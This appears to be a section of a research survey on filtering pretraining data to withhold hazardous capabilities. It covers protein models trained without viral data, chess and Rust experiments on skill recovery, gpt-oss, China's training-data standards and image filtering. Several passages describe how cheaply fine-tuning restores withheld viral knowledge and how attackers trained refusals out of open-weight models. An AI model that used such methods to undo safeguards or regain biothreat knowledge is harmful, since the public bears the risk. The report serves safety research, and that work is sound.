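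Like the tests in *Deep Ignorance*, these don't measure the useful knowledge most closely related to the hazard. Black and colleagues note that weakening a model's abilities with viruses could slow vaccine design during an outbreak.

### Larger models lose more

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models in all three tests. Removing all viral proteins lowered the average correlation in the mutation test by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion. The smaller models showed no statistically significant fall. In the folding test, accuracy on viral proteins fell by 1.7 percentage points at 650 million parameters and by 2.8 at 3 billion.

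Filtering removed most of the improvement that larger models showed on viral mutations. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model's correlation on these mutations rose by 0.196, while the filtered model's rose by 0.071, or 36% as much. On non-viral mutations, the filtered model improved 99% as much as the unfiltered model.

The filtered models still improved on viruses, presumably because some of what they learned from other proteins applies to viral ones. Filtering hurt the two largest models less at predicting whether a mutation makes a viral protein unstable than at predicting whether it affects how well the protein or virus works. Stability depends on chemistry that all proteins share, so a model can learn about it from other proteins however thoroughly viral data is filtered out.

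The team trained each model only once, so chance could account for some of the differences between model sizes. They also stopped after 150,000 training steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. The effect of filtering was still growing then, which suggests that longer training would have increased it.

### Most of the loss was in one viral family

The averages combine very different results for different viruses. For the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the loss in predicting amino acids, counting only families with at least 20 test proteins. This share is partly due to the choice of test proteins, because retroviruses made up about 3% of the viral proteins that the filter removed but at least 18% of those in the test.

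The mutation test shows a similar pattern. In the six experiments on retroviruses, the average correlation fell by 0.342. Those six accounted for a little over half of the total fall across all 31 viral experiments. Retroviruses were also the only family for which the team could be confident that the correlation fell. In nine experiments on the family that includes influenza, the average fall was only 0.018.

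A filter can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned. The unfiltered models were better at retroviruses than at any other viral family, and filtering tended to reduce performance most on the families that the unfiltered model predicted best. ESM-2 is generally weaker on viruses than some other protein models. The small change for influenza therefore doesn't show whether the filter would work in a model that had learned more about it.

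Most of the drop in the model's ability to predict amino acids was for human viruses that are not on the official biosecurity lists the team used. Filtering changed little for some families that governments worry about more, so the average does not show that filtering protects against every virus removed. A developer who relies on such a filter would need to test each family separately and compare the results with those of an unfiltered model.

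### Restoring the lost performance

The team then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins left out of their pretraining. The 3-billion-parameter model needed 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, costing $47 to $79, to match the unfiltered model in predicting amino acids. This training took 0.25% to 0.42% as much computation as pretraining. On the same assumptions, matching the unfiltered model's average correlation in a separate set of 45 mutation experiments cost about $16 to $23.

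The cost was similar to that of the attack on *Deep Ignorance*, but here the recovery was nearly complete. After the same additional training on mutation data, the restored and unfiltered models performed almost equally well. Recovery varied more across individual experiments, and the restored model still trailed by up to 0.136.

Restoring the viral knowledge made the models slightly worse on other proteins. At 650 million parameters, this damage was larger than any caused by the filter, but small compared with what the model regained on viruses. It would do little to deter someone interested only in viruses.

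The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

### When the removed data are public

The $47 to $79 covers chip time but not the work of finding and preparing the viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues consider this omission reasonable because most of the relevant data are already public. O'Brien and colleagues expected that an attacker's main obstacle would be getting suitable text, but attackers mostly don't face that obstacle with protein sequences. They can easily collect viral proteins using the same labels that developers use to filter them out.

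Fine-tuning is an ordinary part of research in this field, so the necessary skills are fairly common too. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that 253 of the 1,196 models in its database were fine-tuned versions of existing ones, most often of ESM-2. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering an open-weight biological model slows or deters misuse but doesn't block it. Filtering still has some value, since people who use the model as released won't get the missing abilities.

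Restricting access to the removed data would make the filter harder to undo. Maiwald and colleagues found some encouraging evidence for this. When they removed only some viral families, the models got worse at predicting those families and stayed about the same on the others. The models seemed to need data from a family to predict it well, so an attacker without that data might struggle to restore the capability.

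In Wei and colleagues' experiment, Evo 2 quickly learned a species from its close relatives, so controls on a single species would probably achieve little. They would have to cover larger groups of related viruses. Even then, a model could regain some ability from other data. When Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model further on mutation data from non-viral proteins only, it closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on viral mutations and 33% on a separate set of viral experiments. An unfiltered model given the same additional training remained clearly ahead, so the missing viral data still made a difference.

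Access controls also cannot recall sequences that laboratories around the world have already downloaded. They could do more for unpublished data, such as new measurements of how mutations change a dangerous virus, but scientists with a legitimate use would then need a quick way to get permission, especially during an outbreak. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a 2026 commentary, warns that outsiders cannot easily judge what a model trained on a closed dataset might be able to do.

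## How cheaply a withheld skill comes back

A protein model trained without viral data still learned something about viruses from other proteins, and restoring most of the missing knowledge took less than $80 of chip time. In November 2026, Mark Marosi and Peter Antal of the Budapest University of Technology and Economics published a more general study of both effects. They withheld single skills from models of chess, the board game Othello, molecules written as strings of characters, nested brackets and web text. They measured how much of each skill the models learned anyway, and how much of the withheld data the models needed to learn the rest later.

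### Chess as a test case

Chess is a convenient subject because its rules determine whether a move is legal. The models were trained to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, written as sequences of moves. The withheld skill was replying to check. When a player's king is under attack, the only legal replies are to move the king, capture the attacker or block the attack. About 7% of positions call for such a reply.

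Marosi and Antal left the replies in the games but ignored the model's errors on some or all of them during training, much as Rathi and Radford did with loss masking. The share of replies that still counted toward training is f. To score a model, they compared the probability it gave to legal replies with the probability it gave to moves that would leave the king under attack. They also measured its background loss, the average error in predicting all the other moves. Comparing models at the same background loss separates the effect of the missing examples from the model's general skill at chess.

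### What the rest of the games teach

A model trained this way could still learn about check indirectly, because the replies were in the text it processed. For a stricter test, Marosi and Antal trained models only on games without any checks, then tested them on the first check in games they had not trained on. These models ranked the player's move highest among the legal replies in 65–68% of cases, compared with 68–71% for fully trained models and 29% expected from random choice.

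The models had learned the rule itself much less well, giving legal moves only 45–52% of their total probability, compared with 85–91% for fully trained models. General chess knowledge was enough to pick out good moves among the legal replies, but it helped much less with identifying which replies were legal.

The models trained without checks had still learned part of the rule. Marosi and Antal found pairs of positions in which one of two moves is legal on the first board and only the other is legal on the second. A model that ignored the board could never prefer the legal move on both. The models trained without checks preferred the legal move on both boards in 65% of pairs at 9.7 million parameters and 78% at 163 million, compared with 93–97% for fully trained models.

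Some of this knowledge came from related positions. Even when not in check, a player may not expose the king to attack, so ordinary games contain many hints about the rule. When the researchers also withheld training on positions where this restriction mattered, their estimate of how much the remaining games taught about check fell by 63%. Withholding random positions reduced it by 33% or 19%, depending on how many they withheld. Critics of filtering worry that models can infer withheld knowledge from related data in this way.

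### How large the gap is

Marosi and Antal derived a formula for the effect of withholding examples. It uses odds, the probability of a legal reply divided by the probability of an illegal one, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. If the check examples and the rest of the games each contribute to a prediction in proportion to their weight, the odds rise in a straight line with f:

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

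Here odds(1) belongs to a model trained on all the check examples and odds(0) to a model trained on none, both at the same background loss. Dividing by odds(1) and taking the natural logarithm gives

shift in log odds = ln((f + τ) / (1 + τ))

Tau (τ) is the amount a model learns about check from the rest of the games, divided by the amount the full set of check examples adds. The researchers calculated it from the models trained with none and all of the check examples, using τ / (1 + τ) = odds(0) / odds(1).

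Early in training, τ was about 0.15. For a model that kept a tenth of the check examples, the shift is

ln((0.1 + 0.15) / (1 + 0.15)) ≈ −1.5

which means that its odds of a legal reply are 22% of the fully trained model's. Later, when the models had become much better at chess, τ was about 0.015:

ln((0.1 + 0.015) / (1 + 0.015)) ≈ −2.2

The odds are now 11% of the fully trained model's. The other model does not get worse, but the fully trained model improves faster, so the gap widens. Over roughly this stretch of training, the odds grew fivefold for models with all the check examples and 1.5-fold for models with none.

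These shifts apply to a single position. Marosi and Antal's scores pool the probabilities from thousands of positions, and where a model is already nearly certain, a shift in log odds hardly changes the probability. The pooled shift is therefore 0.55 to 0.67 times as large, or roughly −0.9 and −1.3 in the two cases. The measured average shift for models that kept a tenth of the examples was −1.07 at 9.7 million parameters and −1.32 at 64 million, though the second figure covers only the later part of training.

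The formula also implies a limit on what a leaky filter can do. As τ approaches zero, the shift approaches ln(f), so a filter with 90% recall can cut the odds by at most a factor of ten. With a perfect filter, the gap has no such limit. In the chess models, over the same range of background loss, the pooled gap grew by 1.39 when f was zero and by only 0.22 when it was 0.3.

For chess, the formula predicted the shifts in the smaller models to within about 0.04 without being fitted to them. For country capitals in 7-billion-parameter models trained on web text, it was off by 0.14, compared with 0.61 without τ. It did worse on six other skills. Before the researchers fitted it to the data, it was off by 0.26 to 0.80 on five of them and by 1.7 on the other. But τ fell in all six as the models improved, so the widening gap is better supported than the exact formula.

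Measurements from chess models of up to 431 million parameters accurately predicted the effect of withholding examples from models of 1.28 billion and 3 billion parameters. A developer could use results like these to estimate a filter's effect before paying for a large training run.

### The cost of bringing the skill back

Marosi and Antal then restored the check examples and trained the models until they assigned 60% of their probability to legal replies. Starting from the most advanced saved versions, this took 0.10–0.78% of the tokens that a model of the same size needed from scratch. In one set of runs, a 64-million-parameter model needed about 270,000 tokens, of which about 19,000 were replies to check, instead of 110 million.

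These figures leave out 50 warm-up steps that prepared the optimizer, the part of the training software that decides how far to adjust each parameter. Including those steps raises the range to 3.1–7.5%. The warm-up used no check examples, so the lower range is the better guide to how much withheld data an attacker would need, and the higher range is the better guide to how much computation.

As the models improved, they needed far fewer tokens to learn the withheld skill. The same 64-million-parameter model needed 11% of the tokens required to learn it from scratch when the examples returned early in training, 0.9% when they returned after twice as much training, and 0.25% near the end. In chess and web text, the number of tokens needed fell about tenfold for each unit of log odds by which a fully trained model at the same background loss exceeded the target. For molecules, it fell about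 fourfold.

A well-trained network might learn any new rule quickly, so Marosi and Antal also taught the models a scrambled rule, which replaced each correct reply with another move according to a fixed code. Models starting from scratch learned the scrambled rule almost as quickly as the real one, but models that already knew chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule. The most advanced 9.7-million-parameter model needed about a tenth of the from-scratch tokens for the scrambled rule and about 0.8% for the real one. General training had therefore reduced the tokens needed to learn even an arbitrary rule by a factor of about ten, and the model's knowledge of chess reduced the tokens needed for the real rule by a further factor of roughly 13.

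A skill with a low score could still return quickly. One model of molecules, trained without the symbols that close a ring of atoms, gave the correct symbol a probability of 0.0004. Two training steps after the examples returned, the probability was 0.36. Among models that scored near the bottom, using the score to predict which of two would recover with less training was right for 53% of pairs, little better than chance. Using the performance of a fully trained model at the same background loss was right for 85%. A language model that scores at chance on WMDP after filtering might therefore be close to regaining the knowledge or far from it.

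Skills were still harder to restore after filtering than after unlearning. Chess models that had never trained on check examples needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn the skill as models that had learned and then unlearned it, when both started with the same probability of making a legal move. Some of the unlearned models recovered most of the skill within 12 steps of training that included no check examples. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a method related to GRAM, Anthropic's removable modules, took as many fine-tuning steps to undo as strict filtering.

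Missed examples weaken this protection. Chess models trained with 3% of the check examples left in needed a quarter as much training to recover the skill as models trained with none.

### Rust in a 7-billion-parameter model

The largest test of a whole subject used Rust, a programming language that made up about 0.22% of the web corpus. Marosi and Antal filtered out documents until 3% of the Rust text was left, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the filtered corpus. They then trained it on another 500 million tokens from the unfiltered corpus, about 1.1 million of which were Rust. For comparison, they gave the same additional text to a model trained without filtering. Each model wrote ten answers to each of 212 small programming tasks.

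| | Filtered model | Unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that compiled, when Rust returned | 17.6% | 44.7% |
| Programs that compiled, 500 million tokens later | 37.4% | 41.1% |
| Programs that passed their tests, when Rust returned | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| Programs that passed their tests, 500 million tokens later | 6.3% | 7.6% |

The filtered model regained Rust vocabulary well before the ability to write Rust programs. After 40 million tokens, it had closed three quarters of the gap in predicting Rust terms. After 63 million tokens, only 16.8% of its programs compiled, slightly fewer than at the start, and the rate rose clearly only after 126 million. A text-prediction test like the one Rathi and Radford used would have shown most of the gap closed before the model got any better at writing valid code.

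To close half of the gap in Rust terms, the filtered model needed 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had used. This figure makes recovery look easier than it was, because the filter had left about 259,000 tokens of Rust in the original training data. Counting those, the filtered model had been trained on 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model had at the same accuracy. Leftover text was not essential, though, because smaller models trained without any text on astronomy, in Rust or in Chinese usually closed half of the gap with 1.9–7.5% of the subject's tokens.

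### Why a filter can work better in larger models and be easier to undo

Rathi and Radford reported that filtering had a larger effect on larger models, up to a 7,000-fold slowdown, and that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining data to recover. Marosi and Antal's results explain how both can be true. The slowdown depends on how much an unfiltered model gains from the withheld examples, while the amount of training needed to recover depends on how much the filtered model still has to learn.

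Leaving check examples out of a chess model's training data puts a strong model further behind its fully trained counterpart than it puts a weak one. But the strong model has already learned most of what it needs to reply to check, such as how the pieces move and which squares they attack. Scale can therefore make a filter look more effective in tests of the released model while reducing the data an attacker needs to restore the skill.

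### Whether recovery costs rise or fall with size

Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models, where larger models needed a larger share of pretraining tokens to recover the withheld skill. They note that this contradicts Rathi and Radford's result.

Much of the disagreement may come from how the two teams set their pretraining budgets. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, so the same number of fine-tuning tokens is a smaller share of a larger model's pretraining budget. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on about 315 billion tokens. *DETER*, which repeated Rathi and Radford's medical experiment and also gave larger models more text, shows how much the pretraining budget matters. The table's shares for *DETER* models assume 20 pretraining tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio it used. The protein figures are for bacteriophages and unclassified viruses.

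| What the filter removed | Parameters | Tokens needed to recover | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical documents | 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.006% |
| Medical documents | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Medical tokens | 113 million | 0.16 million | 0.007% |
| Medical tokens | 1.03 billion | 0.23 million | 0.001% |
| Viral proteins | 150 million | 260–390 million | 0.08–0.12% |
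| Viral proteins | 650 million | 920–1,050 million | 0.29–0.33% |
| Viral proteins | 3 billion | 790–1,310 million | 0.25–0.42% |

With token filtering, the larger medical model needed more text to recover the withheld skill, but that text was a sixth as large a share of its pretraining corpus because the corpus was nine times as large. A stricter filter at the largest size may explain some of the increase in text.

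The budgets are not the full explanation, because larger protein models also needed more tokens, at least up to 650 million parameters. The evidence beyond that size is weak because Maiwald and colleagues tested the 3-billion-parameter model at only four points during fine-tuning. The resulting range for the number of tokens it needed includes the whole range for the 650-million-parameter model.

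They attribute the increase to the size of the performance gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. Their smallest filtered model was hardly worse at viral proteins than the unfiltered one, so it had little to regain. The largest had a gap nearly 30 times as wide, which more than cancelled out its faster learning. The size of the gap probably isn't the full explanation either. At 650 million parameters, the gap was by far the largest for proteins from human-infecting viruses that are not on official biosecurity lists, but performance on them recovered within the first 131 million tokens.

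Marosi and Antal's main tests used a fixed target instead of the performance of an unfiltered model, which rises with size. The tests were therefore more likely to show larger models recovering the skill faster. When Marosi and Antal measured how quickly models closed half of the gap to an unfiltered one, they found no trend with size between 20 million and 300 million parameters.

The attacks also differed in learning rate. Rathi and Radford chose the fastest rate for each model, whereas Maiwald and colleagues used one rate for all sizes, which may have suited some sizes better than others. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of model with the same budgets, targets and tuning.

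The amount of text and computing time needed to restore a skill matters more to an attacker than the share of pretraining they represent. Undoing *DETER*'s document filter took a tiny amount of computation even at the largest model size, though roughly seven times as much as at the smallest. The share of pretraining tokens needed fell by more than 90% between those sizes, but each token takes more computation in a larger model.

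### How far chess and Rust can stand for hazardous knowledge

The rule about check follows from principles that appear in every game. Some of what a weapons builder needs, such as general laboratory technique, is similarly widespread. Other parts are specific facts that can't be inferred from the rest of the corpus. Those are more like the scrambled rule, which took less training to learn than starting from scratch would have, but much more than the real rule.

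An attacker with an incomplete set of examples might also restore only part of a skill. Marosi and Antal took a model trained on games without checks and gave it 3,072 examples of replies to knight checks, which a player cannot block. On new knight checks, the probability of a legal move rose from 57% to 90%. When blocking was the only legal reply, that probability fell from 39% to 35%. The protein models likewise transferred little from one viral family to another.

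Rust is probably easier to regain than hazardous biology. Marosi and Antal point out that the fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance*, which recovered only part of the lost performance, used 0.055% as many tokens as pretraining, while their Rust model trained on up to 13%. But nearly all of the text in the Rust experiment was about other things, and the *Deep Ignorance* attack used more than 250 times as much relevant text, with 305 million tokens of hazardous papers against 1.1 million tokens of Rust. The tests were too different for a precise comparison. Rust may be easier to regain because it has a fixed grammar and is similar to other programming languages, while WMDP tests knowledge of many separate facts.

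The 7-billion-parameter models had also trained on only about 4 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion in *Deep Ignorance*, and even the unfiltered model rarely wrote a program that passed its tests. If the amount of data needed to recover a skill keeps falling as models improve, a well-trained model would need even less to regain one that the rest of its training data supports.

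## Released models trained on filtered data, and China's rules for training corpora

Most of the filtered models described so far were experiments with detailed published results. Companies that filter training data for their publicly released models have disclosed much less. China's official standards call for companies to filter training data, but mostly for a different kind of content.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss models

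In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI removed harmful content from the training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o. The card's training-data section doesn't give the share of text removed or the filters' error rates.

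The filtering probably took little compute compared with training, which took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips for the larger model. OpenAI describes the corpus only as "trillions of tokens", but at the speed Minder and colleagues measured for their harmfulness classifier, scoring 10 trillion tokens would take about 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.24% of the training time. OpenAI also didn't need to collect new labelled examples, because it reused old filters.

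OpenAI also cut several datasets of ordinary biology in the corpus by about half, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers.

### How far OpenAI could push the model

Wallace and colleagues studied how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b by training it further. They assumed the attacker was skilled, had good training software, and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

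They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general abilities. To improve its biology skills, they trained it to search the web and to answer questions from specialist datasets, including WMDP's biology and chemistry questions. They also had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into laboratory protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

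The modified gpt-oss was good at written questions about biological threats but was worse than human experts at correcting laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's four main biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company's safety advisers concluded that the modified model was also below that level.

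Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that they know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported such an attack before release. The test was valuable, but it doesn't show that filtering kept gpt-oss below the "High" level, because Wallace and colleagues had no unfiltered version to compare it with.

### Whether the filter worked

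The closest thing to a comparison used o4-mini, an OpenAI model that performs about as well as gpt-oss on general tests. Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini to do better on biology because OpenAI had not halved the biology datasets for that model. After they trained o4-mini not to refuse, both models' biology scores were about what their general abilities would predict. The researchers concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins", and Casper and colleagues cite this as a case of ineffective filtering.

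That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The known difference between the two models' biology data is that some datasets were halved. Wallace and colleagues don't say whether o4-mini's data had also been through the CBRN filters. If it had, the comparison provides no information about those filters.

Halving a dataset is also a weak intervention, since most facts in biology appear in many documents. Marosi and Antal's formula implies that a model trained on half of the relevant examples would have at least half the odds of predicting correctly as a model trained on all of them. The formula comes mainly from chess and may not hold for biology, but it suggests why halving might have had little visible effect. *Deep Ignorance* instead tested removing nearly all the relevant documents.

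Wallace and colleagues also did not try the most direct attack on a filter, which is to train the model on the documents the filter removed. They acknowledge that this might have increased the model's abilities further, as a similar attack did in *Deep Ignorance*. The OpenAI study therefore gives a good idea of what the released model could do after one kind of training, but not of how much its filter contributed or how long that contribution would last.

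Filtering could also achieve only so much for gpt-oss because someone who found it lacking could download another model. OpenAI compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, open-weight models from three Chinese companies. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them scored close to gpt-oss or higher. OpenAI used this to argue that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, but Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

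### What other developers disclose

Casper and colleagues searched the technical reports of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families from 2025 for any mention of selecting or filtering data for safety.

| What the report contains | Models |
|---|---|
| No mention | DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-Deep, GLM-4.5, LLaDA-8B |
| One to three sentences | Gemma 3, Qwen3 |
| A paragraph | gpt-oss, Nemotron Nano, Phi-4 |
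| A dedicated section | Granite 3.3 |

Six of the ten mention it, but fewer describe pretraining filtering, because some passages are about data for later training stages. On the other hand, a developer may filter without reporting it. Casper and colleagues add that model documentation often leaves out how much data a filter removed and how much computing it took, which makes it hard to work out why filtering succeeds in one model and fails in another.

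Reflection released the open-weight model Beam in 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes no filtering steps aimed at weapons knowledge, and Reflection says it will add filters designed for individual harms in future training. For now, Beam's protection against misuse in biology comes mainly from training it to refuse, and Wallace and colleagues showed with gpt-oss that an attacker can remove refusals almost completely. Reflection rated Beam's biological weapons risk "Limited" because it judged that the model would not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models.

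Z.AI, the Chinese developer of GLM-4.5, now recommends filtering training data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, calls filtering one of the most durable defences available for open-weight models. This is because nobody can reactivate a capability that a model never learned, though an attacker may still be able to teach it cheaply. The framework advises developers not to rely on filtering alone, partly because users can supply the missing information. It makes recommendations and does not describe how Z.AI trains its own models.

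Filtering has become a recognised safeguard among the leading developers. The Frontier Model Forum lists it as a common way to limit what a model can do. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by Isabella Duan and colleagues, counts it as one of five current safeguards, alongside later training, monitoring, access control and testing before release. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

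The developers' accounts of filtering for gpt-oss and Beam omit basic information: the share of the corpus removed, the error rate, and the results of an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. For Claude Opus 4, outsiders can't even tell whether Anthropic used a weapons filter. Training an identical unfiltered model at this scale would be very expensive, but a developer could easily report the share removed, and could estimate the error rate by having experts check a sample. Publishing these two figures would not give an attacker the hazardous text.

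A developer could in principle prove to outsiders that it had excluded certain data without showing them the corpus. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods for producing such proofs, but these currently require too much computation for training runs with trillions of tokens, so the public has to rely on developers' own statements about what they excluded.

### China's limits on training sources

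In February 2024, China's national technical committee on cybersecurity standards (TC260) published a technical document titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). It applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. These companies assess their services against it and submit the results when they file with the authorities.

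A national standard from China's market regulator (SAMR) and standards agency (SAC), GB/T 45654-2025, followed in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November that year. The "T" in its number marks it as formally recommended rather than compulsory, but it supports the same filing system. The standard, whose short English title is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets out two kinds of check on training data.

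The company first takes a random sample from each source it wants to use. A source can be a website, a data supplier or an existing public dataset. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy information", the company must not collect from that source. It samples the data again after collecting it, and if the share is above 5%, it must not use the source for training. It can check the samples by hand, with keywords or with a classifier.

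The company then filters everything that remains. The 2024 document told companies to "thoroughly filter out all" illegal and unhealthy information, which no filter with imperfect recall could do. The 2025 standard drops the word "thoroughly" and requires companies to filter all the data to remove such information. It is much easier for a company to show that it filtered its whole corpus than to show that nothing got through.

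Sampling is a practical way to judge a large source. If around 5% of a source's documents are unwanted, a random sample of 1,000 is usually enough to estimate that share to within 1.4 percentage points, however large the source is. Sampling works poorly for rare content. If one document in a thousand is hazardous, more than a third of such samples will contain none. The 5% limit would also allow up to 50,000 unwanted documents per million, so catching them depends on the filter.

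The result of the source check depends on how the company defines a source and how it checks the content. Suppose half the pages on a website are unlawful. The site fails if the company checks it separately, but if it makes up 1% of a public dataset that the company checks as a whole, it adds only half a percentage point to the dataset's unlawful share. In *Deep Ignorance*, the keyword list flagged 8.42% of the main corpus, and adding a classifier reduced this to 0.94%. Under a 5% limit, the corpus would have failed with the keyword list alone but passed with the classifier added.

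The 2025 standard sets a separate pass rate for the trained model, requiring at least 90% of a sample of its outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. This applies to the model's own outputs, so a company cannot meet it by adding a program that blocks bad answers afterwards. However, the company can train the model to avoid bad answers, so a good result is only indirect evidence of a clean corpus.

Companies must also obtain people's consent before training on their personal information, and separate consent if the information is sensitive. Meeting this requirement for text collected from millions of web pages would be far harder than meeting the 5% limit. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated the standard, questions how enforceable its stricter measures are, given the intense competition among Chinese AI companies and how quickly they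 release models.

### Unlawful content and hazardous knowledge

"Illegal and unhealthy information" covers 29 of the 31 listed risks and is very different from the knowledge that O'Brien and Anthropic's researchers tried to remove. CSET notes that some of the 31 risks, such as bias and the disclosure of personal data, are concerns in many countries, while others reflect Chinese censorship, including rules on how to answer questions about China's history and political system.

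The 2024 document mentions biological and chemical weapons in its general provisions, under which companies should watch for long-term risks such as AI that deceives people or copies itself. The limits on training sources are in a separate chapter. A paper on how a virus spreads is lawful scientific literature, so a filter for unlawful content would probably not remove it.

The results for Chinese open-weight models fit this reading. DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking were all released after TC260-003. When OpenAI bypassed their refusals, all three seemed able to bring together information on every stage of creating a biological threat. Their developers may have filtered thoroughly for the content the rules cover, but what they removed was not enough to keep this knowledge out. China's rules show that a government can ask for filtering across a whole industry, but they don't test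 filtering for weapons knowledge.

### What is known about compliance

Chinese companies filter their training data. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) cites a 2024 Financial Times article on how Chinese engineers begin by removing problematic information and building lists of banned keywords. But the companies publish little about their filtering. DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud company helped draft the 2025 standard, yet Casper and colleagues found no mention of safety-related data selection in DeepSeek-R1's report and only a few sentences about it in Qwen3's.

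More is known about how the authorities check a model's answers. Ball and Hackemann report that China's internet regulator has companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

The need for so many refusals suggests that the companies don't expect filtering to remove the forbidden subjects completely. Financial Times journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. A model that had learned nothing about such criticism would have had more trouble writing the answer. One anecdote about one model can't show how well corpus filtering works in general. The state's most detailed instructions may not be public. China issued the final version of a companion standard on pretraining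 and fine-tuning data in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy when it translated the draft, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*.

### Whether better filters help censors

Ball and Hackemann argue that the methods AI safety researchers develop can work just as well for censorship, because a filter's owner decides what counts as harmful. A classifier that recognises papers on dangerous viruses differs from one that recognises accounts of a massacre only in its training examples.

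Filtering worries them, and attracts safety researchers, because users can't trick a model into revealing information it never learned. Such tricks sometimes work on a model that was only trained to withhold information, and Ball and Hackemann discuss the view that they are a kind of insurance for people living under censorship. The effects can also spread across borders. Ball and Hackemann cite evidence that even Western models give censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, because much of the available simplified Chinese text has already passed through Chinese government controls.

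Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, and they consider the reply that governments have other ways to censor AI. China, for instance, can keep foreign models out. This reply is partly convincing. Chinese companies were already using keyword lists in 2024, a year before *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's experiment appeared, and a state that controls its publishers and websites doesn't need a new classifier to suppress a well-known event. Filtering is also the hardest to use of the methods Ball and Hackemann compare, because it requires control of the whole training process and a great deal of computing.

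But better classifiers could make censorship more precise. A keyword list can remove pages that name an event. As Ball and Hackemann point out, a language model can recognise a viewpoint that has no fixed vocabulary, and improved models are making this easier. Research on separating dangerous from harmless biology could help a censor remove criticism of a government while keeping other text about its history.

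The weaknesses of filtering also limit its use for censorship. People with an open-weight model could probably restore its knowledge of a suppressed piece of history as easily as its knowledge of dangerous biology, if someone had kept the texts. This would help most users less, because they rely on a company's chatbot and may not know that anything is missing.

The best reply to Ball and Hackemann is therefore that outsiders should be able to see what a developer removed and have other models to choose from, a point the two largely make themselves. A developer with a narrow weapons filter could publish its definition of hazardous content and let independent auditors inspect samples of the removed text in confidence. A censor would find this much harder to accept. Companies now describe their safety filters too briefly for the public to check that they are used only for their stated purpose.

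European law offers part of this. Ball and Hackemann note that the EU's AI Act already requires providers to disclose their training methods and data to the authorities, and suggest extending this duty. According to Tse and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of open models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them, test them against attackers, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties concern what a model can do and how its developer manages the risk. Unlike China's standard, they do not limit the share of unlawful content in a training source.

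## Removing explicit images, abuse images and personal data

China's 5% allowance for unlawful content in a training source would be hard to defend for people's bank details or images of child abuse, because every item that gets through can harm someone. Developers who have tried to remove such material from image and text collections have found some of it easy to detect and some very hard.

### Explicit images in DALL·E 2

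OpenAI trained DALL·E 2, an image generator it released in 2022, on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. To keep the model from producing graphic violence or sexual content, before training OpenAI built classifiers for both and removed the images they flagged.

For each category, the team wrote a specification and gathered a few hundred images that fitted it and a few hundred that didn't, which was enough to train a crude classifier. They improved it through active learning, in which the classifier helps choose the images that people label next. To train the classifier to raise fewer false alarms, they set its threshold low enough to flag nearly all the unwanted images, along with many harmless ones, and had people label the flagged images. Most were harmless, so the labellers also saw less disturbing material.

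This procedure cannot find the images a classifier misses, because nobody checks what it doesn't flag. The team therefore trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data and noted which violent or sexual images these versions tended to get wrong. The team then searched the unlabelled collection for similar-looking images, and people labelled those too. A round took minutes on OpenAI's computing cluster.

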